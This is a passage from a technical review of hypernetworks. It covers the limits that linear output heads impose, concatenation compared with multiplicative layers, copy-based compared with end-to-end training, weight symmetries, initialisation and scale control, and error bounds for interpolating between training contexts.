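*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* describes a shift from generating whole networks to generating modules and changes to existing weights. *Position* (2026) likewise considers hypernetworks most practical for small outputs such as LoRAs, and finds that the best evidence for generating full sets of weights comes from diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise added to the weights of trained networks, so unlike a hypernetwork trained on task error, they need a collection of trained networks as training data.

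Sharing weights also allows the target network to use pretrained parts. When Xiong and colleagues replaced HyperVLA's pretrained image network with one trained from scratch, average success fell from 63% to 31% on one robot and from 40% to 5% on another, even though the version without pretraining was trained for six times as many steps. This drop comes from giving up pretraining, which a hypernetwork that generated the whole target network from scratch would also have to do.

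### The limit set by a linear output layer

A linear output layer also restricts which sets of weights can occur. For the small network with a 16-number embedding, the list of all generated weights is

θ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₁₆v₁₆

where b and each v are fixed lists of 4,994 numbers. Only the sixteen coefficients depend on the context. All the networks that the hypernetwork can generate therefore lie in an affine subspace of at most 16 dimensions, which is the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet. A larger context encoder can place contexts differently on the sheet, but it can't reach a point outside it. The same holds if a radial-basis generator computes the coefficients from distances to reference contexts, or if the coefficients mix a set of learned modules.

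As an example of this restriction, let x be a velocity on a plane, c an angle, and y the speed in the direction of that angle. The correct weights in y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are cos c and sin c, which trace a circle as c varies. If the embedding has only one number, a linear head generates weights along a straight line. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the weights can be correct for at most two directions. An embedding with two numbers allows correct weights for every direction.

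A flat 16-dimensional sheet can pass through any 17 points, so a 16-number embedding allows up to 17 training contexts to have unrelated weights. With more than 17 contexts, the weights have to be related. If a hundred contexts need weights with nothing in common, many of them will get poor weights.

The restriction can matter sooner for an unseen context, because training fits the directions v to the training contexts. If a new context needs a weight change that no combination of these directions provides, the hypernetwork cannot generate it from any embedding, even one fitted to data from that context. The context itself may limit the weights further. If c is a single number, the generated weights form one curve on the sheet, however many numbers the embedding has.

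However, the restriction applies to weights, and many different weight settings compute the same function, so the sheet only has to contain one good setting for each context. *Modular Deep Learning* describes experiments that trained networks within a randomly chosen subspace of their weights. The smallest dimension that gives 90% of the performance of full training is the task's intrinsic dimension. For language tasks, it falls as pretraining proceeds, and it is lower for larger models. This suggests that a low-dimensional change to a large pretrained network can often be enough. But the measurements concern one task at a time, whereas a hypernetwork needs a single subspace that works for all its contexts, though it can learn the directions of that subspace instead of drawing them at random.

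A low-rank change loosens the restriction a little. If linear heads generate B and A, the entries of BA contain products of pairs of embedding entries. With a 16-number embedding, the resulting matrices can span as many as 152 dimensions. They still form a surface with only 16 degrees of freedom, but that surface can be curved.

### What concatenation does to a layer

Concatenation needs no output heads. The weight matrix of the network's first layer has a part Wₓ that multiplies the data and a part W_z that multiplies the context:

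W[x; z] + b = Wₓx + (W_z z + b)

The expression in brackets doesn't contain x, so it acts as a bias that depends on the context, while Wₓ stays the same in every context. *MetaSDF* (Sitzmann, Chan and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes concatenation as a special case of a hypernetwork, one with a single linear layer that generates only biases. Its concatenation baseline adds the context again at the third layer, which generates more biases but still no weight matrix.

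If the hypernetwork generates a matrix, the context multiplies the data. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, write such a layer as

f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

Here W is a three-dimensional array with one number for every combination of a context entry, a data entry and an output. The generated matrix is zᵀW + V and the generated bias is zᵀU + b. Setting W to zero is equivalent to concatenating the context with the data as input.

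Some methods fall between adding context as an input and generating a full weight matrix. If the generated matrix is zero except on its diagonal, the context only rescales each data entry, and the hypernetwork outputs 64 numbers for a 64-by-64 matrix instead of 4,096. Many gating mechanisms work this way, and the recurrent hypernetwork of Ha and colleagues does something similar by rescaling the rows of a fixed matrix. A diagonal matrix can strengthen, weaken or flip the sign of an input, but it can't combine different inputs. Full matrices also take more memory during training, because when every example in a batch has its own context, the computer has to hold a separate matrix for each one.

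These equations describe a single layer. In a deeper network, the shifted bias enters a non-linear function, most commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias can therefore switch a unit on or off, so a concatenated context can change how the network responds to x. This lets a concatenation network approximate multiplication, but only within limits.

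### A worked example

Let s be a sensor reading and u the command that a controller should send to a motor. The context c is 1 if the motor is wired normally and −1 if it is wired in reverse, and the correct command is

u = cs

A linear layer that receives the reading s and the context c computes u = αs + βc + γ. Its slope in s is α in both contexts, but the correct slope is 1 in one and −1 in the other. If both contexts are equally common and the readings are spread symmetrically around zero, the best it can do is set α, β and γ to zero, so the motor never moves.

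Two ReLU units are enough for a much better solution:

ReLU(s + c) + ReLU(−s − c) − 1 = |s + c| − 1

For c = 1 this equals s when s ≥ −1, and for c = −1 it equals −s when s ≤ 1. The network is therefore exact in both contexts for readings between −1 and 1. If all the training data lie in that range, the training error is zero and doesn't show that the network fails outside it. But at s = 2 and c = −1, the output is 0 instead of −2. At s = 3 it is 1 instead of −3, so the motor turns the wrong way.

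With other weights, the network can be exact over a wider range. For example, |s + 10c| − 10 is exact for readings between −10 and 10. But no ReLU network that receives s and c as inputs is exact for all s, however wide or deep it is. Once its weights are fixed, changing c from 1 to −1 can change its output only up to a limit that doesn't depend on s. The correct outputs differ by 2|s|, which exceeds that limit when |s| is large enough.

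A generated weight has no such limit. With u = w(c)·s and w(c) = c, the command is exact for every reading. A linear layer can produce the same result if it receives cs as an input feature, but the designer must know in advance that this product matters. A hypernetwork can form such products without the designer specifying which ones matter.

This is an advantage for new readings in known contexts. As in the earlier one-weight example, training determines w only at the contexts it covers, which here are 1 and −1. The same is true of the later experiments on sign-reversed controls. Multiplication has no advantage when the effect of context is additive, since a linear layer on s and c can already represent u = s + c exactly.

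Prompting a language model differs from concatenation in this sense because the prompt adds items to the sequence rather than entries to a vector. Attention then multiplies quantities computed from the prompt by quantities computed from the text, so Jayakumar and colleagues count it as a multiplicative interaction. However, Ruder and colleagues report that learned prompt vectors entering only at the first layer perform poorly in smaller models and on some harder tasks.

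### How much multiplication adds

Jayakumar and colleagues prove that multiplicative layers enlarge the set of functions a network can represent exactly. They start from ordinary ReLU networks and replace every linear layer with a multiplicative one. The new networks can still compute everything the old ones could, because setting W to zero turns a multiplicative layer back into a linear one. They can also compute x², if x serves as both data and context. A ReLU network can't, because its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. (The published proof argues that every ReLU unit leaves a kink in the graph. Kinks can cancel out, but the conclusion is still correct.)

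The theorem concerns exact representation, which is rarely necessary. Jayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. The practical difference is in how many parameters the approximation needs and how easily training finds them.

They measured this on three simple functions of two vectors, with random inputs. For each function, they looked for the smallest network with one hidden layer that reached a mean squared error of 0.1. For gating and for the dot product (multiplying matching entries and adding up the results), the number of parameters an ordinary network needed seemed to grow exponentially with the length of the vectors, while the number a multiplicative network needed grew quadratically. The ordinary network was better for adding the vectors.

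The exponential growth probably reflects the difficulty of training at least as much as a lack of capacity. A product can be written as a difference of two squares,

xz = ¼[(x + z)² − (x − z)²]

and ReLU units can approximate each square with a series of short straight pieces. An ordinary network can therefore approximate a dot product with a number of parameters that grows far more slowly than exponentially. The experiment gave each network 6,000 training steps, and training evidently didn't find such solutions.

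Multiplicative layers also helped on larger problems. In a test on 30 games in a three-dimensional world, a multiplicative layer given the game's identity did better than separate output layers for each game. A version that inferred its context from the agent's memory did about as well or better, and matched the best earlier method at 73% of human performance. In a language model, multiplicative layers lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 36.7 to 30.3, although the number of parameters also rose from 88 million to 110 million.

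The games were the same in training and testing, so that result shows less interference between known contexts but provides no evidence about new ones. In a smaller experiment that did test new contexts, the model had to infer a new curve from a few of its points and predict the others. Replacing the last layer with a multiplicative one gave better predictions than concatenation did, even when the context was fed into every layer. The new curves came from the same random process as the training curves, so this is evidence about interpolation.

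### How large the target network must be

Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, ask how large the network that processes the data x must be. The data consist of m₁ numbers and the context of m₂ numbers, all between −1 and 1. The correct output is a smooth function of both, and the model's error must be at most ε for any data and context.

For a fixed context, a hypernetwork's target network only has to approximate a function of x, whereas the main network in a concatenation model has to handle x and the context together. The table gives the results for functions with bounded first derivatives. The last column is calculated with m₁ = 2, m₂ = 3 and ε = 0.1, and it shows only the trend because it ignores the unknown constant factors.

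| Model | Size of the network that processes x | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | ε^(−m₁) is enough | 100 |
| Concatenation, embedding of fixed length | at least ε^(−(m₁+m₂)) | 100,000 |
| Concatenation, embedding of any length | at least ε^(−min(m₁+m₂, 2m₁)) | 10,000 |

The bounds for concatenation hold however large the context encoder is. They assume that the outputs of the encoder and the main network do not change too sharply as their inputs change, and the third row also requires a bound on the main network's first layer. They also assume that no network of the given kind matches the correct function exactly, that the function has a single best approximation, and that adding a unit always improves the approximation. Galanti and Wolf tested the assumption of a single best approximation by training pairs of networks from different starting points to imitate the same function.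 The networks in a pair usually ended up much closer to each other than to that function.

The proof for the hypernetwork starts with a target network large enough to approximate any smooth function of x. It shows that good weights for this network can vary continuously with the context. A large enough hypernetwork can approximate any continuous mapping, so it can approximate the one from context to these weights.

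The theorem's weak point is that it requires a "large enough" hypernetwork without limiting its size. In general, that size grows like ε^(−(m₁+m₂)/r), where r is the number of derivatives with known bounds, so the complexity has only moved from the target network to the hypernetwork. This can still be useful when the hypernetwork runs once and the target network runs many times, as in HyperVLA.

A further theorem does limit the total size, to the order of ε^(−m₁/r) + ε^(−m₂/r), but it assumes that good weights are a linear combination of a small, fixed number of smooth features of the context. Good weights for all contexts must then lie in a low-dimensional subspace, like the one a linear output layer imposes. Galanti and Wolf compare this total with the size an ordinary network needs for the hardest smooth functions. The comparison is uneven because an ordinary network might also need far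 fewer parameters for functions with this special structure.

None of these results involves training data. In the proofs, the hypernetwork is chosen using the correct function for every context, while a trained hypernetwork has information only from its training contexts. Galanti and Wolf say their analysis does not show that gradient-based training finds such hypernetworks, but they take their experiments as a sign that it does.

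One experiment compared a hypernetwork with a concatenation model, each with about a million parameters in the part that processes the context. The correct output was a weighted sum of the entries of x, with weights that another network computed from the context. The hypernetwork had the lower test error when the context-processing part had at least three layers, and only the hypernetwork improved with more layers. The task suits a hypernetwork unusually well, since a generated linear layer computes this kind of sum. In a second experiment, the context was an image, x was a rotated copy of it, and the models had to find the angle. The hypernetwork was again clearly better, on both handwritten digits and object photographs.

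In the published NeurIPS reviews of Galanti and Wolf's *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020), one reviewer called these comparisons unfair because both models used the same training settings. Galanti and Wolf responded by varying the learning rate, but the reviewer wanted all the settings tuned separately for each model. Another reviewer asked whether needing fewer parameters improves generalisation to unseen cases, and noted after reading the reply that the example it gave showed no difference between the two approaches.

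## Training the generator and controlling the scale of its output

Galanti and Wolf's theorems show that good hypernetworks exist, but not how to find one. Training can go wrong because the loss function favours unsuitable weights, or because the generated weights are so large or small that the target network can't learn. An unsuitable loss can go unnoticed until someone tests the hypernetwork on a context between the training contexts.

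### Two training objectives

The training described so far minimises the average task error:

L_task(φ) = average of L(f(x; h(c; φ)), y)

End-to-end training requires inputs and correct outputs from every training context, and a target network that gradients can pass through. It does not require networks already trained for individual contexts.

The alternative is to train a separate network for each context, save its weights θ\*(c), and train the hypernetwork to copy them:

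L_copy(φ) = average of ‖h(c; φ) − θ\*(c)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so this loss adds up the squared differences between generated and saved weights. Copying requires one trained network per training context, which can take a lot of compute because a thousand contexts require a thousand training runs. Once these networks exist, training the generator doesn't require task data or running the target network.

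A small copying loss doesn't guarantee a small task error, because some weights affect the output more than others. In y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, suppose x₁ is usually around 100 and x₂ around 1. An error of 0.1 in w₁ changes the output by about 10, and the same error in w₂ changes it by about 0.1, yet both errors add the same amount to the copying loss.

Copying is also the stricter objective for a hypernetwork with a linear output layer. The weights it can produce lie in a flat subspace, and that subspace has to pass close to the particular weights that each separate training run reached, even if other weights would work equally well.

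Cai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Optimization-Oriented Hypernetworks for Implicit Neural Representations*, compared the objectives on 3D objects. The hypernetwork received six images of an object and generated a NeRF, a small target network that stores the object and can draw it from any viewpoint. The training set had about 98,600 objects, each with images and a separately trained NeRF, and the test used about 4,000 other objects. The table gives the quality of new views in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenfold smaller squared error. HyPoGen and LDMI are earlier hypernetworks, and HyperDiffusion is a diffusion model that learns from saved weights and cannot train on images alone.

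| Trained on | HyperDiffusion | HyPoGen | LDMI | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved weights | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Images | – | 24.9 | 26.2 | 28.8 |
| Both | 17.5 | 25.5 | 26.5 | 27.8 |

All three hypernetworks did much better when trained on images than on saved weights. For the newest one, the gap was 6.8 decibels, which means training on images made the squared error almost five times smaller. Adding the saved weights to the images helped the two older hypernetworks slightly and made the newest one worse. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to some weights mattering more than others and how much is due to the symmetries described below. Text-to-LoRA, which generates language-model adapters from task descriptions, also compares the two objectives.

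### Why copied weights can average to a useless network

The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so the swap is called a weight symmetry. A layer of 64 neurons has 64! (about 10⁸⁹) orderings, and separate training runs generally end up with different ones.

The absolute value of x gives the simplest example, because two ReLU neurons can compute it:

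|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Network A has incoming weights 1 and −1, network B has incoming weights −1 and 1, and both have outgoing weights 1 and 1. They compute the same function, but averaging their incoming weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

A hypernetwork trained to copy A and B for the same context would learn this average, just as the single weight for loaded and unloaded robots settled halfway between the two correct ones. Here, however, the description is complete, and the average is wrong even though both targets are correct.

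The problem can also arise when every training context has a single target. Suppose the correct output is |x| in every context, and the saved networks are A for c = 0 and B for c = 1. A hypernetwork that interpolates linearly copies both perfectly. In between, it generates the incoming weights 1 − 2c and 2c − 1, so the network computes

f(x) = |1 − 2c| · |x|

At c = 0.25 the output is half of what it should be, and at c = 0.5 it is zero, even though the function doesn't depend on the context and so should be the easiest possible case to interpolate. The training loss is zero, so it doesn't reveal the error.

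Like reordering neurons, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the function unchanged. Averaging network A with a version rescaled this way gives incoming weights of 2.5 and −2.5 and outgoing weights of 0.625, so the result computes 1.5625|x| instead of |x|. A LoRA has a similar problem. Its weight change is a product BA, which stays the same if both factors change sign, but averaging (B, A) with (−B, −A) makes both factors zero, so the averaged adapter doesn't change the model's weights.

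End-to-end training reduces the problem because the loss depends on what the network computes. Networks A and B both have zero loss, so the hypernetwork can settle on either order, but their average has nonzero loss. A change of order between c = 0 and c = 1 would therefore cause a large error if there are training contexts in that range. If there are none, the loss does not penalise the change.

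*Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes two ways to initialise a hypernetwork. Bias-HyperInit puts one ordinary set of initial weights into the biases of the output layer, so that every context starts with the same target network. Weight-HyperInit gives each context its own random target network, but this is exact only for a linear hypernetwork that takes one-hot context identifiers. Bias-HyperInit looks like the better choice for unseen contexts, because each neuron starts with the same role in every context and training only has to adjust that role.

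A common starting point also helps with copying. If the networks are all fine-tuned from one base network, their neurons tend to keep corresponding roles, and averages of their weights can work well. If the networks already exist and came from different starting points, alignment can reorder their neurons before the hypernetwork copies them. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* describes Git Re-Basin, which looks for the ordering that brings two independently trained networks closest together. In the example above, swapping B's neurons turns B into A, so their average is correct. For larger networks the match is only approximate, and reordering doesn't correct differences in scale.

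### Generative models that reproduce their training networks

Some models learn the distribution of saved weights across a collection of trained networks, rather than copying one particular network for each context. They then sample new networks from that distribution, as image generators do with pictures. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sampled networks are really new in *Generative Modeling of Weights*.

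They examined four methods. Hyper-Representations compresses the weights of image classifiers into short codes, draws new codes similar to those of the best classifiers, and decodes them into weights. G.pt is a diffusion model that takes a set of weights and a target loss, and outputs weights meant to reach that loss. HyperDiffusion generates networks that each store a 3D shape. P-diff learned from 300 versions of one classifier, saved at consecutive steps of a single training run.

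Zeng and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each generated network and those of its nearest training network. G.pt trains on reordered copies of its networks, so for G.pt they checked every possible reordering. For comparison, they also measured the distance from each training network to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The table shows the average distances, which are comparable only within a row because network sizes differ between rows.

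| Method | Training network to nearest other training network | Generated network to nearest training network |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.11 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.03 |

All three methods generated networks that were closer to a training network than an independently trained network would be. For HyperDiffusion, 94.4% of the generated networks were within a distance of 10 of a training network, while no two training networks were within 50 of each other. The generated 3D shapes were nearly identical to training shapes, apart from details such as the edges of an aircraft's wings.

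Small differences in weights could still produce useful differences in behaviour, so the study included a baseline that needs little compute, which adds random noise to the weights of networks from the training set. For classifiers, it measured novelty by how little a network's mistakes overlapped with those of any training-set network. At the same level of novelty, the noisy networks were often at least as accurate as those from Hyper-Representations and G.pt. HyperDiffusion had no clear advantage over noise either.

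P-diff beat the noise baseline. Its networks were further from the training networks than those were from one another, but this is unsurprising because the training networks were versions saved moments apart. The generated weights clustered around the average of the training weights, and averaging 16 of the saved versions gave similar accuracy and similar mistakes. This shows that averaging can work well when networks share an origin, unlike in the example with |x|.

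The remedies normally used against memorisation in image generators didn't help these models much. Zeng and colleagues shortened training, changed the size of the generative model, and added dropout (switching off random units during training) or noise. A narrower version of HyperDiffusion raised the average distance from 7.03 to 22.47, still far below 109.5, but produced slightly worse shapes. A version of G.pt with fewer layers reached 3.70, about the distance between training networks, but its networks' accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%.

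Training on copies of the networks with their neurons reordered did not solve the problem either. With one extra copy of each network, HyperDiffusion no longer produced meaningful shapes, and with three it failed to converge. Hyper-Representations already trained with reordering, yet when its autoencoder reconstructed two versions of a classifier that differed only in neuron order, the reconstructions differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points on average. Zeng and colleagues suggest architectures that treat reordered networks as identical by design.

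These findings apply only partly to end-to-end hypernetworks. Zeng and colleagues exclude hypernetworks because their training signal comes from the task rather than from saved networks. An end-to-end hypernetwork therefore has no saved weights to memorise. The researchers also didn't test any of the four methods on generating a network for a described but unseen context, so the study doesn't measure generalisation in the sense used here. The findings are more relevant to hypernetworks trained by copying, which do learn from saved weights, though they learn to match a particular network to each context.

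An end-to-end hypernetwork can still give a new context almost the same weights as the nearest training context. This isn't always a failure, because the two contexts may need the same weights. Researchers can adapt the study's method to compare the generated weights with those of the nearest training context. If the generated weights don't perform better on the new context, the hypernetwork has shown no benefit over a look-up table.

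### Initial weights of the right size

An ordinary network starts from random weights, and their variance, a measure of their spread, determines whether training can begin. Consider a layer with d inputs whose weights and inputs are independent and average zero. For an output y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d,

Var(y) = d · Var(w) · Var(x)

Standard initialisation sets Var(w) = 1/d, so that signals keep the same size from one layer to the next. (For ReLU layers it uses 2/d, because ReLU removes about half of the signal.)

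Chang, Flokas and Lipson (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks*, a paper first presented in 2020, showed that this rule goes wrong when applied to a hypernetwork. For a generated weight w = H₁z₁ + … + H_k z_k, with output-layer weights H and an embedding of k numbers,

Var(w) = k · Var(H) · Var(z)

The generator's output layer has k inputs, so the standard rule gives its weights H a variance of 1/k. If the embedding entries have a variance of 1, the generated weights also have a variance of 1, but a target layer with d inputs needs weights with a variance of 1/d. With d = 500 at every layer, the variance of the signal grows 500-fold per layer and is 62.5 billion times too large after four linear layers.

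Another common rule uses the number of outputs instead of inputs, and it usually makes the generated weights too small rather than too large. For an embedding of 50 numbers and target layers 500 neurons wide, the signal's variance falls to a tenth of its previous value at each layer.

The correction is to choose the hypernetwork's initial weights so that the generated weights have the right variance:

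Var(H) = 1 / (d · k · Var(z))

In the example with d = 500, k = 50 and Var(z) = 1, this is 1/25,000. Chang and colleagues double the value for ReLU target layers and halve it if the hypernetwork also generates biases, because the biases also add variance. They call this method hyperfan-in. A second version, hyperfan-out, keeps the size of the gradients constant, rather than that of the signals. They found no good reason to prefer either.

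Before this, many researchers relied on Adam, an optimiser that hides much of the problem because it rescales each gradient according to its recent size. Chang and colleagues used plain gradient descent to expose it. With standard initialisation based on inputs, a convolutional classifier on CIFAR-10 did not train at any learning rate they tried. With the version based on outputs, it began to learn only after about 270 passes through the data, while with either hyperfan method it learned immediately. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, training with the input-based rule started at a far higher loss and was slower, even though the target network had batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers. These experiments show that a hypernetwork can start learning, which it must do before it can generalise, but they are not evidence that it does generalise.

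Some target networks tolerate even less variation. Cai and colleagues generated SIRENs, networks that use sine waves in place of ReLU and need initial weights within a narrow range. For a layer with 256 inputs and their frequency setting of 30, the limit is √(6/256)/30, or about 0.005. They therefore multiplied each generated weight by a learned factor that started at a suitable size. Without these factors, reconstruction quality fell from 27.7 to 11.8 decibels on faces and from 49.3 to 8.6 on climate maps. LDMI, the earlier hypernetwork, failed to train at three of five target-network widths. With the factors, it trained at all five, though its quality at the smallest width dropped from 22.1 to 20.4 decibels.

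### How the size of the context changes the output

The corrected formula contains Var(z), so it works only for embeddings of the expected size. Some contexts have much larger embeddings than others, which produce much larger weights.

The effect is exact in a hypernetwork with ReLU layers and no biases. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, as long as the factor is positive, and the same holds for multiplication by a matrix. Doubling the context therefore doubles every generated weight. If these weights fill three layers that also have no biases, each layer contributes a factor of two:

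f(x; h(2c)) = 2 · 2 · 2 · f(x; h(c)) = 8 f(x; h(c))

The choice of units alone can then decide whether training works. Recording a mass in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the context by 1,000 and the output by a billion. The gradients of the output with respect to φ grow by the same factor, so a step size that suits small contexts can be far too big for large ones.

Real hypernetworks usually have biases, but these normally start at zero. Gonzalez Ortiz, Guttag and Dalca (2023), in *Magnitude Invariant Parametrizations Improve Hypernetwork Learning*, found that they stay close to zero early in training, and that the size of the generated weights still rose with the size of the context at the end of training. They proposed two changes. The first scales the context to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces it with two numbers:

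E(c) = [cos(πc/2), sin(πc/2)]

This vector always has length 1, and its direction encodes the context value. If a context contains several numbers, each is encoded as a separate pair. The second change adds the hypernetwork's output to a learned set of shared weights, θ = θ₀ + h(E(c)), so that the target network can start from an ordinary initialisation.

The table shows their final test results, given as accuracies for the first two tasks and overlap scores out of 100 for the other two. The first two tasks are classifying digits and flowers with a random context. The third is aligning brain scans, where the context sets how smooth the deformation has to be. The fourth is labelling regions of brain scans, where the context sets how much the network shrinks the images internally. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, here with momentum.

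| Task | Adam, standard | Adam, with both changes | SGD, standard | SGD, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Flowers | 78.1 | 83.2 | 1.4 | 75.4 |
| Scan alignment | 71.0 | 72.1 | 54.3 | 70.5 |
| Scan labelling | 81.4 | 84.4 | 75.3 | 78.8 |

The flower task has 102 classes, so an accuracy of 1.4% means the standard hypernetwork learned almost nothing with SGD. The problem was less visible with Adam, as it is with poor initialisation, but the changes still helped. Each change alone also sped up training. The test contexts came from the same range as the training contexts, so the results mainly show better training, not better generalisation to distant contexts. The encoding is a weakness for distant contexts because it repeats every four units, so a scaled context of 4.5 gets the same weights as 0.5.

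Ordinary normalisation is not a substitute. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If the context only scales a fixed vector by a positive factor c, then c cancels and the normalised values no longer depend on the context. Batch normalisation usually preserves the dependence on the context's size, because it divides the values for every context in the batch by the same number.

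A similar problem arises when the context is a set. In *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, where the context is the set of available measurements, the simplest encoder adds up one vector per available measurement. At the start of training, the expected squared norm of the generated weight vector is therefore proportional to the number of measurements. With 16 measurements instead of 4, the weights are typically twice as large, and three generated layers without biases would make the output eight times as large.

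The paper's first remedy is to give each missing measurement its own vector, so that the sum always has the same number of terms. The vectors for missing and present measurements can come to differ in size during training, so the hypernetwork also divides the embedding by its length. This division would turn any context that is a single positive number into 1, but an embedding with many entries keeps its direction. Early in training, a penalty pushes the average squared weight in each generated layer towards the value it would have under standard initialisation.

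### Scale and step size during training

Good initialisation doesn't keep the generated weights at a reasonable size throughout training. Ordinary training often uses weight decay, which pulls all learned weights towards zero. In a hypernetwork the learned weights are φ, and shrinking them limits the target network's weights only indirectly. In *HyperNetwork Designs for Improved Classification and Robust Meta-Learning*, Babu, Savarese and Maire found that applying weight decay to φ did not improve generalisation to new images, and penalised the size of the generated weights instead. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 76.8% for one target network and from 76.0% to 79.2% for another.

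Babu and colleagues had already gained about five percentage points on each network by removing the biases from the hypernetwork. This gain can be reconciled with the analysis by Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, in which missing biases make the weights proportional to the context. Babu and colleagues used learned embeddings for the layers of one network, and training can adjust the size of those embeddings. Training cannot change the size of a measured mass, so removing the biases would make the proportionality permanent.

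*HyperFastRL* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that generates controllers for chaotic physical systems from a physical parameter. The hypernetwork also generates a scale factor for each neuron, which starts near 1. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of the hypernetwork can stretch its input, so a small change in the parameter cannot cause a very large change in the controller's weights. This stabilises training but makes abrupt changes between neighbouring contexts harder to learn.

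Xiong and colleagues, who built the robot controller HyperVLA, looked at how far a single training step moves the generated weights. In ordinary training with learning rate α, a step changes a weight θᵢ by −αgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for that weight. In HyperVLA, the step instead changes each coefficient φᵢⱼ in the output heads by −αgᵢzⱼ, and the generated weight therefore changes by about

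Δθᵢ = −α gᵢ (z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₂₈²)

The formula leaves out the bias and the change in the embedding. The last layer of HyperVLA's context encoder gives the embedding's entries an average square of 1, so their squares sum to about 128, and each step is about 128 times as large as in ordinary training. Xiong and colleagues correct this by dividing the embedding by √128, which reduces the sum to about 1.

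The same calculation shows how training affects contexts it never uses. If a new context has the embedding z′, the step changes its weight θᵢ by

Δθᵢ′ = −α gᵢ (z₁z₁′ + z₂z₂′ + … + z₁₂₈z₁₂₈′)

A training step on one context changes a new context's weights in much the same way if their embeddings point in similar directions, and in the opposite way if they point in opposite directions. If the embeddings are at right angles, the step changes the new context's weights only through the bias and the encoder.

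These formulas hold for plain gradient descent. Adam moves each coefficient by roughly α regardless of the size of its gradient, so a generated weight moves by about α times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For 128 normally distributed entries, that is about 102α before the division and 9α after it. The correction is therefore incomplete with Adam, although Xiong and colleagues report that it works well in practice.

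In HyperVLA, the division mattered most for unseen contexts. Without it, success on two tasks with new instructions fell from 39% to 19% for stacking cubes and from 52% to 31% for putting an aubergine in a basket. On two tasks with familiar instructions, success stayed at 48% on one and rose from 21% to 27% on the other. Standard errors were up to 13 percentage points over five training runs, so the result for the aubergine task in particular could be partly chance.

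## Interpolation between training contexts

A hypernetwork that works well in its training contexts also works well in the contexts between them if the ideal weights vary smoothly with the context, the training contexts are close together, and the generated weights do not fluctuate sharply between training contexts. These conditions bound the error at a new context.

### A bound on the error

Let θ\*(c) be the ideal weights for a context c, and suppose that c lies at a distance δ from the nearest training context cᵢ. At cᵢ the generated weights differ from the ideal ones by at most ε, the training error. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Call this constant K_h for the hypernetwork and K_θ for the ideal weights. Between cᵢ and c, the generated weights move by at most K_hδ and the ideal weights by at most K_θδ. In the worst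 case they move in opposite directions, and the errors add up:

‖h(c) − θ\*(c)‖ ≤ ε + (K_h + K_θ)δ

If a weight change of length 1 alters the target network's output by at most K_f, the output differs from the ideal network's output by at most

K_f · [ε + (K_h + K_θ)δ]

In the one-weight model y = w(c)·x, K_f is |x|, so the same error in the weight produces an output error ten times as large at x = 10 as at x = 1.

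Weight symmetries allow many choices of θ\*, but the bound needs only one that varies smoothly. Vlachas, Vlachas and Chatzi (2025), in *Beyond Static Models*, give conditions under which such a choice exists for networks that forecast physical systems. The system's behaviour must change smoothly with the context, which rules out sudden switches. The best weights for each context must also be an isolated minimum of the loss, ignoring reordered and rescaled copies. A small change of context then moves the minimum only slightly, and some hypernetwork can follow it as closely as desired across the whole range. The proof doesn't show that training on a limited number of contexts finds this hypernetwork. The isolated minimum is also a strong assumption, because the weights of a large network can usually move in many directions without affecting the loss.

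The smoothness of the generator matters as much as that of the ideal weights. In the running example, where the ideal weight is c² and the training contexts run from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, the generator w(c) = c² + sin(2πc) is correct at all five training contexts because the sine is zero there. But at c = 0.75 it outputs −0.4375 instead of 0.5625. The generator is continuous and has zero training loss, but its output changes too fast between the training contexts.

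*HypEMBER* (2026), a method for controlling physical systems with varying parameters, relies on small changes in the context producing small changes in the generated weights. The size of these weight changes depends on the hypernetwork's design. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding noise to the embeddings of a hypernetwork that generates models of brain activity. Accuracy dropped sharply when the hypernetwork generated full weight matrices, but dropped much less under low to moderate noise when it generated matrices of rank 5. Each embedding represented one recorded trial rather than a measured condition, so the test measured sensitivity to the embedding, not performance in new contexts.

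### The spacing of the training contexts

Suppose the generator in the running example joins the five training points with straight lines. Between neighbouring contexts a and b, the line lies above the curve c² by

(c − a)(b − c)

This error is largest halfway between a and b, where it equals (b − a)²/4. With a spacing of 0.5, the largest error is 0.0625. At c = 0.75, for example, the generator outputs 0.625 instead of 0.5625. Halving the spacing to 0.25 quarters the largest error, to about 0.0156.

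The bound is thirty times the actual maximum error. The ideal curve has a slope of at most 4 and the steepest line a slope of 3.5, so with δ = 0.25 the bound is (3.5 + 4) × 0.25 = 1.875. It allows for the line and the curve moving in opposite directions, whereas here they rise together. It also shrinks only in proportion to the spacing, while the actual error shrinks with the square of the spacing because a smooth curve is nearly straight over short distances.

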